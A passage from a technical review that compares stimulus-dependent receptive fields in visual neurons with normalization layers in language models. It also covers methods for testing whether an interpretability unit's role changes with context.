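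If the signal that divides a cell's response has different stimulus preferences from the cell, noise and a natural film could activate that signal differently even when both drive the cell equally. In the cat's thalamus, Bonin and colleagues found that the region supplying the signal responds strongly to very coarse patterns, so a film rich in such patterns could activate it more than noise does. Matching the effective contrast of the cell's filter across the two stimuli therefore doesn't guarantee that the dividing signal is matched.

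Bias is a smaller concern in the study by Lesica and colleagues than in most studies that used regression. They simulated the responses of an LN cell with a known filter to Gaussian noise and to their film, and found no significant difference between the filters estimated from each. The simulation does not cover cells that sum light nonlinearly across their receptive fields.

The study also does not show how fast the correlation effects are, because the filters were estimated from minutes of data. The contrast effects may be fast. For one cell, local contrast varied between 0.27 and 0.43 during a single film, and filters from the high- and low-contrast moments differed in the same way as filters from the two versions of the film. For a second cell, whose part of the image varied less in contrast, the two filters were nearly identical. Fast gain control would produce both results, though these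 are only two examples.

### Extra filters with natural scenes

Changes in a single filter may hide changes in how many filters a cell appears to have. Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, fitted cells in the cat's visual cortex with

r = F[g₁(c₁) + g₂(c₂) + …]

where each c is the output of one spatial filter, each g is a curve for that filter, and F converts the sum into a firing rate. They chose the number of filters by testing which ones were statistically significant.

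The cats saw separate blocks of Gaussian noise and photographs with the same overall contrast. Each image appeared for a thirtieth of a second and was followed by a blank of the same length. The researchers could estimate filters from both ensembles for 53 orientation-selective cells. The photographs yielded more filters than the noise in 78% of these cells and fewer in 8%. One cell, for example, had three filters with photographs and one with noise. In 90% of the cells, the noise filters were combinations of the photograph filters, apart from differences too small to affect predictions.

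Almasi and colleagues attribute the extra filters to what they call feature contrast, or how strongly a cell's preferred patterns appear in the stimulus. Cortical filters resemble edges and bars, which are common in photographs and rare in noise. The output of one example filter had a range of 5.9 with photographs and 1.7 with noise, even though the two sets of images had the same overall contrast.

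A smaller range of filter outputs could keep a filter from being detected even if the cell hasn't changed. If a filter's contribution to firing grows as the square of its output, reducing the output by a factor of 3.5 reduces the contribution by a factor of about 12. The filter could then pass the significance test with photographs but not with noise.

The researchers tried to rule this out in three ways. Because the cells fired 78% more spikes to photographs than to noise, the researchers matched the spike counts, and 83% of the cells they tested still had extra filters. They also gave the noise model all the filters found with photographs, but this did not improve its predictions of held-out responses to noise. Finally, they compared the response curves within the range of feature contrasts that noise produced. If the cells had not changed, the curves from photographs and noise should have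 agreed there, but they differed in every cell that lost filters.

The last check is less decisive for the missing filters than it appears, because the noise model has no filter in those directions and its curve is therefore flat by construction. The comparison shows that the photograph model predicts some response there, but not how precisely the noise data rule it out. The failure to improve predictions is more direct evidence, though a contribution could be too weak to improve them.

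For the filters that both ensembles revealed, a given feature contrast produced a larger response during noise than during photographs in 52 of 53 cells. Almasi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of adaptation, but accept that surround suppression could contribute. Divisive normalization that does not adapt would produce the same pattern if photographs activated the normalization pool more than noise did. Their model adds and subtracts the contributions of filters, so it cannot represent this division.

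They also argue that maximum likelihood makes their filters unbiased. This holds when the cell belongs to the family of models being fitted, but otherwise the best fit can depend on the stimuli, as it does for simpler models. The study makes low spike counts an unlikely explanation and shows that a single LN filter is not enough. It cannot distinguish adaptation from fast gain control or from a fixed rule outside its family of models, because it did not follow the change over time.

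### Stimuli with the same spectrum

If cells adapted only to the power spectrum, two ensembles with the same spectrum would give the same filter, because L_A = L_B in the equation when P_A = P_B at every frequency. Sharpee and Victor compared two such ensembles in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry* (2009). The ensembles had the same first- and second-order statistics but different features.

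The measured receptive fields in the visual cortex still differed. Components that covered a larger area changed more. Odd-symmetric components, such as a light bar beside a dark one, changed systematically, while even-symmetric components, such as a light bar between two dark ones, did not. Sharpee and Victor suggest that the features altered the strength of signals that neighbouring light and dark regions generate within the cortex.

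This result shows that adaptation to contrast or the spectrum cannot fully explain how cortical filters depend on stimuli. A change in overall gain cannot explain the result either, since it would affect odd and even components alike. But a fixed nonlinear cell is also sensitive to higher-order structure, so the comparison does not show whether the cell's state changed. The result also raises a doubt about the original cat recordings, in which film and noise differed in both spectrum and features. Sharpee and colleagues leave open whether their cells adapted to the spectrum, the features or both.

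A cell's measured receptive field can differ between types of noise. *Adaptation of the Simple or Complex nature of V1 receptive fields* describes recordings from inside cortical cells during sparse noise, dense noise and noise made of small striped patches. Researchers call a cell simple if it distinguishes light from dark at a given position, and complex if it responds to either. The same cell's receptive field looked more simple with dense noise and more complex with the other two. But when the researchers applied each receptive field to the stimulus used to measure it, the simple and complex parts made the same relative contribution to the cell's response for all three types of noise.

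This resembles the equation for the power spectrum, in that a cell's weights change to offset a change in its input. It also rules out one kind of fixed cell. Suppose a cell computes x + x², where x is its filtered stimulus, with a mean of zero. If x doubles in size, the first term's contribution doubles and the second's quadruples. The balance between them shifts while the weights stay the same, whereas in the recordings the weights changed and the balance stayed the same. Fixed cells with a ceiling or a divisor are harder to rule out, because their fitted weights can also fall as the input grows, so finding that the balance is stable does not show what maintains it.

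### Ganglion cells in the marmoset

The retina is useful for repeating the comparison because its circuits are simpler and, when isolated, receive no feedback from the cortex. Vystrčilová and colleagues analysed 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. They fitted an LN model to each cell's responses to white noise and, separately, to its responses to a natural film with simulated eye movements. The model's centre and surround were both bell-shaped and could have different time courses.

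To test each spatial filter on both noise and natural scenes, the researchers kept the spatial part of each model and refitted its temporal filter and output curve to the other stimulus. The refitting prevents a change in gain or timing from being mistaken for a change in the spatial filter. The researchers then compared the refitted model's predictions with those of a model fitted entirely to that stimulus, measuring accuracy as the correlation with the cell's average response.

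| Cell type | Loss when a film filter predicts noise responses | Loss when a noise filter predicts film responses |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Large OFF | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| ON parasol | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On average, every filter predicted responses less accurately when transferred to the other stimulus, but filters measured with noise lost little accuracy on the film, except in ON parasol cells. The film may simply constrain the filter's fine details less tightly than noise does, because it has little power at high frequencies. Differences in how reliably the cells responded do not explain the asymmetry, because responses to repeated presentations were equally consistent for both stimuli.

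The surround was stronger with the film than with noise in all four cell types, but only the midget cells had larger centres. A second model, which used freely adjustable weights instead of bell-shaped regions, gave the same results for the surround and for midget and parasol centres.

Vystrčilová and colleagues think the cells do not engage the surround during noise. They argue against the alternative explanation, that the film merely made the surround easier to measure. Surrounds are a well-known feature of ganglion cells, so they reason that an accurate noise filter should have contained one.

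A cell's measured receptive field could differ between noise and natural scenes even if the cell does not adapt. Suppose a fixed cell has a weight of 1 on a central pixel and −0.005 on each of 100 surrounding pixels, so the surround weights add up to −0.5. All the pixels have a standard deviation of 1. In white noise, the surrounding pixels mostly cancel. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.05, so leaving them out of the model changes the variance of its output by only a quarter of a percent. If all the pixels brighten and dim together, the surround removes half of the centre's signal, and leaving it out doubles the output. A fitting procedure that stops when predictions no longer improve could therefore miss the surround when the stimulus is noise but detect it when the stimulus is natural film.

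White noise can reveal a surround, as it did in Chichilnisky's recording from a macaque cell. Simulating a cell with a fixed surround could show whether these recordings contained enough spikes to do so. The noise also always came before the film, so a slow change in the preparation would look like an effect of the stimulus.

The stronger surrounds did little to whiten the film, although they look like the adjustment that efficient coding predicts. Vystrčilová and colleagues passed the film through each cell's filter and compared the resulting spectrum with a flat one. In ON parasol cells, the noise filters flattened the spectrum by 3% and the film filters by 10%, at the frequency where the effect was greatest. An artificial filter with a surround designed for whitening flattened it by 88%. In the other three cell types, the measured filters had a negligible effect.

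Two papers interpret Sharpee and colleagues' results in cats in opposite ways. Vystrčilová and colleagues say the cat cells shifted towards lower spatial frequencies with natural film, like their own midget cells. Almasi and colleagues found a slight shift towards higher frequencies with photographs and say that this agrees with the cat study. The cat results give some support to both readings. Sensitivity to static coarse patterns fell during the film, but at 2 Hz the preferred frequency was 21% higher in filters from noise than in filters from the film. The direction of the shift depends on the speed of the pattern and on whether one looks at the whole tuning curve or only its peak.

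Retinal cells also have fixed nonlinearities that an LN model leaves out. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* finds that, in the same four groups of marmoset cells, contrast within the receptive field affects how the cells combine light from different places. *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity* (Yu, Turner and colleagues, 2022) reports that macaque ON parasol cells combine light nonlinearly for some stimuli but are insensitive to the spatial structure of natural images, partly because the cones adapt. OFF parasol cells do not show this difference between stimuli. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues, 2026) finds that two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer retina contribute substantially to responses to natural stimuli.

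The marmoset recordings show that a single spatial filter in an LN model does not work equally well for both ensembles. They do not clearly rule out any of the four explanations, although a change in gain or timing alone is unlikely. Vystrčilová and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would measure both filters with a third, shared stimulus, which their recordings did not include.

### A design that separates the explanations

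Hosoya and colleagues used a shared probe in the retina, and the same approach could be used to compare noise with natural scenes. An experimenter would expose the cell to white noise, natural film, and Gaussian noise with the film's power spectrum, following each with short bursts of the same probe. Including the spectrum-matched noise would separate the effects of the spectrum from those of higher-order structure. Regression on the responses to this noise could also estimate an LN cell's filter without bias.

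| Explanation | Filters measured during the three ensembles | Filters measured with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Biased estimate of an LN cell | The two kinds of Gaussian noise agree, but film differs | Same after all three |
| Fixed nonlinear cell with a short memory | Can differ between all three | Same after all three |
| Fast gain control | Can differ, but one model with a divisor fits all three | Same once the divisor has caught up |
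| Slow adaptation | Differ increasingly with exposure | Differ at first, then converge |

The probe filters measured after film and after spectrum-matched noise should agree if slow adaptation depends only on the spectrum, and differ if it also depends on higher-order structure.

The probe has to be short because the cell also adapts to the probe. With 5-second probes separated by 40 seconds of renewed exposure, collecting the 5 minutes of data that Sharpee and colleagues needed for one filter would take 60 repeats. Each ensemble would therefore take 45 minutes, and all three would take two and a quarter hours, before allowing for the slower adaptation to noise.

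## Normalization layers as gain control in language models

Language models also divide their internal signals by a measure of overall activity. Engineers designed this divisor, so its pool and constant are known and don't have to be inferred from recordings. The equation shows how unrelated content can weaken a neuron's response while every weight stays fixed.

### The residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, or channels. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

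A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, works on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update at each block as

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

where h is the residual stream and F is the block's computation. The block receives a normalized copy of h, while h itself continues to the next block with only the output of F added. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

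### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Most recent models use root mean square normalization, or RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here xᵢ is one channel, γᵢ is a learned weight for that channel, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some models, including the older GPT-2 family from OpenAI, use layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean μ of the channels:

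LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(variance(x) + ε) + βᵢ

where βᵢ is a learned offset.

For a vector of four channels, (2, 2, 2, 2), with every γ set to 1, the mean of the squares is 4, so RMSNorm divides each channel by 2 and the first becomes 1.0. If the fourth channel rises to 10, the mean of the squares is 28, the divisor is 5.29, and the first channel becomes 0.38. A neuron that receives only the first channel now gets 62% less input because the fourth channel changed. If it responds only to inputs above 0.5, it stops responding.

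LayerNorm can change a channel's sign. With every β at 0, it turns the first channel of (2, 2, 2, 2) into 0 and the first channel of (2, 2, 2, 10) into −0.58, because the 10 raises the mean from 2 to 4.

*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) points out that RMSNorm preserves the ratios between channels because it divides them all by the same number. In the terms used for sensory cells, RMSNorm changes the gain of a neuron's input but not the shape of the neuron's filter.

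### Comparison with the brain's divisor

RMSNorm has a counterpart for each term in the biological equation for divisive normalization.

| | Visual system | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to be divided | A cell's drive, usually with negative values set to zero | One channel, positive or negative |
| Pool | Nearby cells, often with unequal weights | All channels at one token, with equal weights |
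| Constant | Large enough to matter at low contrast | Too small to matter |
| Memory | A short time window, sometimes with slow adaptation as well | None |

The constant in RMSNorm's denominator is so small that doubling the whole vector leaves the output almost unchanged. A block's normalized input therefore carries almost no information about how large the original vector was. A cortical cell with a sizeable constant would respond more strongly when contrast doubled from a low level.

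The divisor also keeps no record of earlier tokens, so earlier text affects it only through what attention has added to the current vector. Suppose a token's vector is (2, 2, 2, 2) at the start of one document, but in another document attention adds 8 to the fourth channel. After normalization, the first channel is 1.0 in the first document and 0.38 in the second. The same vector would give the same result after any text, so this is apparent adaptation, produced by a fixed rule. The example doesn't show whether the context also changes what a unit represents.

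Attention contains a second kind of normalization, softmax, whose pool does extend over earlier text. It converts the current token's match with each available token into a positive number and divides each number by the total. If two tokens have values of 1, each gets half the attention. Adding a third token with a value of 8 reduces each of their shares to a tenth.

### Neurons that set confidence

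Earlier work had identified neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that these neurons act mainly through the divisor in the final LayerNorm. They write to directions in the residual stream that the output matrix almost ignores. This lengthens the residual vector, so LayerNorm divides everything else in it by a larger number.

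Suppose a three-channel vector is (3, 1, 0), and that after RMSNorm the first two channels serve as the logits for two possible next tokens. The logits are 1.64 and 0.55, which give the first token a probability of 75%. If a neuron adds 6 to the third channel, the logits shrink to 0.77 and 0.26, and the first token is still more likely but its probability falls to 62%. The neuron acts like a mask grating, which does not drive a visual cell but increases the divisor that normalizes the cell's response.

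To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which reflects how poorly it predicts the next token. They did this with the divisor free to change and again with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it.

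Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families, including LLaMA 2. When a passage of text repeats, the neurons lower the probability the model assigns to the repetition continuing. The researchers interpret this as a hedge against confident mistakes.

### Removing LayerNorm after training

If models use the divisor in this way, removing it should hurt their performance. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm from the smallest GPT-2 model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

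The researchers replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing them all at once broke the model irreparably, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model further after each replacement. They also added a penalty that encouraged vectors at different tokens to have similar standard deviations. As a control, they gave each original model the same amount of further training with LayerNorm in place.

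| GPT-2 model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

These losses are for web text similar to that used in the further training. The increase of 0.025 for the largest model means it gives the correct next token about 2.5% less probability on average. More training did not close the gap.

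For ordinary text, then, a trained GPT-2 model can do without a gain that changes from token to token if it can adjust its weights. Part of this adjustment made the vectors more similar in length, so that a fixed divisor could do nearly the same job as a changing one. In the medium-sized model with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600, far longer than the vectors at other positions. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500.

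The fixed divisor did much worse on unusual text. On the Pile, a broader collection, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, while its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A very small number of sequences caused the difference. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never appeared in the web text, such as certain control characters, the average loss was 2.40, close to the original model's 2.37. Dynamic gain seems to matter most for input unlike anything the fixed gain was set for.

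The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In the medium-sized model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabling the three strongest confidence neurons increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm, as Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts. Baroni and colleagues suspect that these neurons' lack of effect does not explain all of the overconfidence.

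Removing the divisor also showed how much it can distort measurements. Researchers commonly estimate an attention head's direct effect on the logits by holding the final divisor at its value from the original run, which ignores how removing the head would change the divisor. These estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect in the original small model, and the error was zero in the version without LayerNorm.

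Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out normalization during the original training instead. In models of up to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, replacing the divisors inside the layers with fixed scaling raised the loss by about 0.7–1.5%. The final divisor was harder to remove because the logits grew rapidly without it. Once a model gives the correct token the highest logit, it can lower its training loss by scaling up all its logits. A penalty on the size of the last vector largely prevented this growth.

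### Replacing the divisor with a fixed curve

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, tried a different substitute for normalization. They plotted the output of LayerNorm against its input in trained vision and speech models. Each token's points formed a straight line, but the slope varied between tokens. In the deeper layers, the points from all tokens together formed an S-shaped curve.

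In the four-channel example, RMSNorm turns the 2 in (2, 2, 2, 2) into 1.0 and the 10 in (2, 2, 2, 10) into 1.89. The input is five times as large but the output is less than twice as large, because very large values tend to occur in vectors with large divisors. An experimenter who ignored the other channels would see one fixed curve that levels off.

Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization layer with such a curve, which they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

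DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Dynamic Tanh multiplies its input by α and then applies tanh, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Despite the name, the gain does not respond to each token, because α is set during training and then stays fixed. In a vision model, α closely followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's input during training.

With α at 0.5, γ at 1 and β at 0, DyT maps a channel value of 2 to 0.76 and a value of 10 to almost exactly 1, whatever the other channels contain. DyT therefore prevents unrelated content from changing a channel's gain, but unlike RMSNorm it distorts the ratios between large and small channels. It also rules out confidence neurons of the kind Stolfo and colleagues found, because one channel can no longer reduce the gain of the others.

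Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With DyT, the final training loss was at most 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm, and average scores on 15 tasks were the same. The starting value of α needed careful tuning in the language models, with smaller values for larger models. Their vision models needed the levelling-off that tanh provides, and training failed when they removed tanh but kept α.

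If the squares of the other channels always add up to C, RMSNorm turns a channel's value x into √d x / √(x² + C), where d is the number of channels. This is a fixed S-shaped curve, so it can replace the divisor computed from each vector. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a curve of this type and shows that it matches normalization's treatment of extreme values more closely than tanh does.

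The choice of curve makes some difference. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested many curves and preferred one based on the error function, which has a similar S shape. In a small GPT-2 model, this curve gave a loss of 2.94 on new text, the same as LayerNorm, compared with 2.97 for DyT. LayerNorm still had the lowest loss on the training text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve fits the training data less closely because it cannot adjust to each input, and that this can help with new data.

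In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) found that the effect of DyT depends on the amount of training data. In a 64-million-parameter model, DyT lowered the loss on new text by 27.3% after training on 1 million tokens, but raised it by 18.8% after training on 118 million. With little data, the normalized model had memorized its training text, and DyT limited this. Verma trained every model on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in a typical efficient training run, so the increase in loss may be different in models trained for longer.

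### Very large activations that rescale the rest

Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and the universities of Edinburgh, Stanford and Tsinghua argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that models actively use the divisor during training. They studied residual sinks, their term for a few channels whose values are much larger than the rest at almost every token. Their hypothesis, outlier-driven rescaling, is that these channels serve mainly to change the divisor and so rescale the other channels.

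The learned weights γ support this idea. In one model, most were close to 1, but the weight for the channel with the largest values was as low as 0.004. If γ is close to zero for the fourth channel of (2, 2, 2, 10), the output is about (0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 0), so the large value reduces the other channels but is itself nearly absent from the output. Raising that value from 10 to 20 would reduce the other three outputs to about 0.20.

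A large value that stays the same at every token would also act like the constant in the biological equation. RMSNorm gives the same output for (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2). If the fourth channel is held at 10, the first channel becomes 0.20 for (1, 1, 1, 10) and 0.38 for (2, 2, 2, 10), so the output keeps most of the difference in size. The experiments do not separate this role from rescaling that varies between tokens.

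To test whether rescaling matters, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. They replaced RMSNorm with DyT, which they describe as removing normalization. They also added gates, which multiply signals by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its current input. One set acted on the output of attention, and another came after RMSNorm or DyT.

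| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| RMSNorm, gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| RMSNorm, both sets of gates | 430 | 1.951 |
| DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| DyT, gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| DyT, both sets of gates | 53 | 1.969 |

DyT almost eliminated the very large activations, but the loss rose substantially and training was stable only at the lowest learning rate tested. Adding the gates reversed most of the increase in loss. With RMSNorm and no gates, capping the activations directly made training fail at a cap of 100 and raised the loss slightly at a cap of 1,000.

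The recovery with gates is good evidence that rescaling based on the current input helps, at least under these training conditions. But the gates set a separate gain for each channel, which a single divisor cannot do. When the researchers used one shared gate per token after RMSNorm, the large activations shrank about as much, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without this gate. The improvement over ordinary RMSNorm therefore seems to need separate gains for each channel. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why rescaling is necessary for effective training.

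Sun and colleagues reached a different result with DyT in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The DyT model predicted text about as well as the model with RMSNorm, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 10.0 compared with 10.1. Its largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in the RMSNorm model.

Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 for their standard model and kept the other settings fixed when they switched to DyT. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043 for their standard model, but DyT without gates worked only at 0.0005. RMSNorm may be valuable partly because it allows faster learning, an advantage that a comparison at a low rate would not show. This explanation is tentative because the models also differed in size and design.

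Sun and colleagues focused on extreme values at a few tokens, mainly the first token of a text and punctuation. At these tokens, the divisor can shrink the other values almost to zero. RMSNorm turns (1, 2, 3, 1000) into about (0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 2), and (3, 1, 2, 1000) into almost the same vector. Attention can then use the token as a fixed reference point regardless of which word it contains. The DyT model still attended strongly to its first token, so it had learned another way to create this reference point.

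### Normalization during learning

During training, the divisor also affects the error signals that travel backwards through the model and determine how each weight changes. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) shows that RMSNorm can multiply the size of these signals by at most the largest γ divided by the root mean square of the vector. If γ is 1 and the root mean square is 500, the signal shrinks at least 500-fold. Very large activations could therefore protect earlier layers from strong error signals at tokens that receive a lot of attention.

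In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. The network learned to recognize clothing in pictures whose brightness varied at random. Built-in layer normalization improved its accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely.

The researchers then removed the built-in normalization and trained inhibitory units to replace it. One group of these units subtracted from the excitatory units' activity, and another divided it. The inhibitory units learned to keep the mean and spread of the activity close to their targets, but the network was still less accurate than with built-in normalization. Its accuracy matched only when the researchers also applied layer normalization's effect on the error signals. Subtracting the mean error from each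 unit's error was enough to close the gap, but rescaling the errors alone was not.

Eyono and colleagues conclude that if inhibitory normalization helps the brain learn, it probably has to act on learning signals as well as on activity. Subtracting the mean may have mattered only because, in their task, a change in brightness added the same amount to every pixel. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean from either activity or errors, yet it performed within 0.7% of LayerNorm in Verma's small language models.

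## Testing whether a language-model unit changes its role with context

A neuron in a language model can respond to questions about songs in one collection of texts and to dates in another, even though the model's weights stay fixed while it runs. Either the neuron's role depends on the context (the text before the current token), or the researcher's description of it was too narrow. The same problem arises for any unit, whether it is a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

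To tell the possibilities apart, a researcher can label the unit on several collections of text and check whether random directions get equally good labels. The researcher can then vary the context and the token one at a time, and test how the unit affects the model's output in each context.

### Labelling a unit on several corpora

Researchers usually label a unit by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a label based on one corpus can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an older language model from Google, and took a vector of 768 numbers from its final layer for each sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and ranked the sentences by how strongly they activated it.

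The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The top sentences for many other neurons also differed between corpora. Annotators who read the top ten sentences for 25 neurons found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

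Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how narrow each corpus is. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector. Each corpus therefore covers its own region of the model's space, and the sentences that score highest in one region may have little in common with those that score highest in another.

A unit with a fixed rule can produce this result. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 for a question about a song, 2 for a sentence that begins with a date, 1 for a character taking out an object, and 0 for anything else. Judging by the top ten sentences in each corpus, a researcher would conclude that the unit detects songs in Quora questions, opening dates in Wikipedia, and characters taking out objects in novels. The researcher has to sample sentences from the whole range of activations, because even if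 the corpora were pooled, the top ten sentences would all be about songs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on individual words. They sorted each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from fifth to fifth for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some neurons do have a stable relationship with certain words, but these relationships are much rarer than any one corpus would suggest.

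The annotators added some error of their own. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 patterns in 25.

### Comparing with random directions

Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons. They also found one for 82% of random directions in the same space, but for only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

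Comparing a unit with a random direction shows whether the unit stands out from others in the same model. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights tests whether the label depends on anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to many cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions that appeared to respond to emotion.

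The result for random directions in BERT may not apply to every kind of neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the coordinates of a layer's output vector, while most recent work on neurons concerns the hidden units inside feed-forward blocks. Each hidden unit passes its own input through a nonlinear function, so there is more reason to expect it to differ from a random direction.

### Varying the context and the token separately

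A researcher can place the same token after different texts and compare the unit's activations. A difference shows that the activation depends on context, but not that the unit's role has changed. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose activations depend on the surrounding text. One distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its activation at the word "the" could differ between a British and an American article, even though its role in both would be to distinguish the two varieties.

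The researcher then tests many tokens in one fixed context and repeats the test in a second context. Suppose a unit seems to detect animals. The table shows its activation in a neutral context and three ways a second context could change it.

| Token | Neutral context | Lower gain | Added input | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| horse | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| table | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

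A normalization layer could cause the lower gain by dividing the unit's input by a larger number. In the next column, the context itself drives the unit, adding the same amount for every token. The unit still prefers dogs in both cases, so the original label holds. The label fails only in the last column. These measurements are best made before the neuron's nonlinear function, which can make an added input look like a change in gain.

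A unit's preference for certain tokens can change between contexts even if its role does not. For example, if the second context is a story about a dog named Table, an animal detector should respond to "table", because the unit receives the model's vector for the token in its context, and that vector may now represent a dog.

Park and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of this, which Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) use as a test in *Priors in Time*. The model reads a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, where each word stands for a point and can be followed only by its neighbours. What the model learned about these words in training does not help it predict the next one. As the context grows, the model's vectors for the words reorganize to reflect their positions in the graph. A unit that responded to a word's ordinary meaning could therefore respond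 quite differently by the end of the sequence, although its weights did not change.

### Testing the effect on output

What activates a unit is a separate question from what the unit does to the output. A neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. The context can change the size and sign of the activation, but not the vector.

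Later layers may still use the same vector differently in different contexts. To test this, researchers can switch the unit off in each context and measure how the model's predictions change. They can also steer the model by adding a direction to its activations and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. If a unit's activation follows a concept in every context but removing the unit never affects the output, the unit may only be correlated with whatever the model uses.

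### A factuality direction that reverses

Changes of this kind can occur within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, and "yes" was the correct answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and recorded its activations at the answer token. They then used regularized logistic regression to find the direction in these activations that best predicted whether the answer was true.

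Lampinen and colleagues first used regression to fit a "factuality" direction on which true answers should score higher than false ones. When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few exchanges with reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones. The regression might have found a direction that tracks the answer the model is expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted the direction using questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify true answers in both.

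They tested the new direction on two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. A different model had produced each conversation, and the researchers replayed the text as if Gemma had written its side. At several points they measured

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

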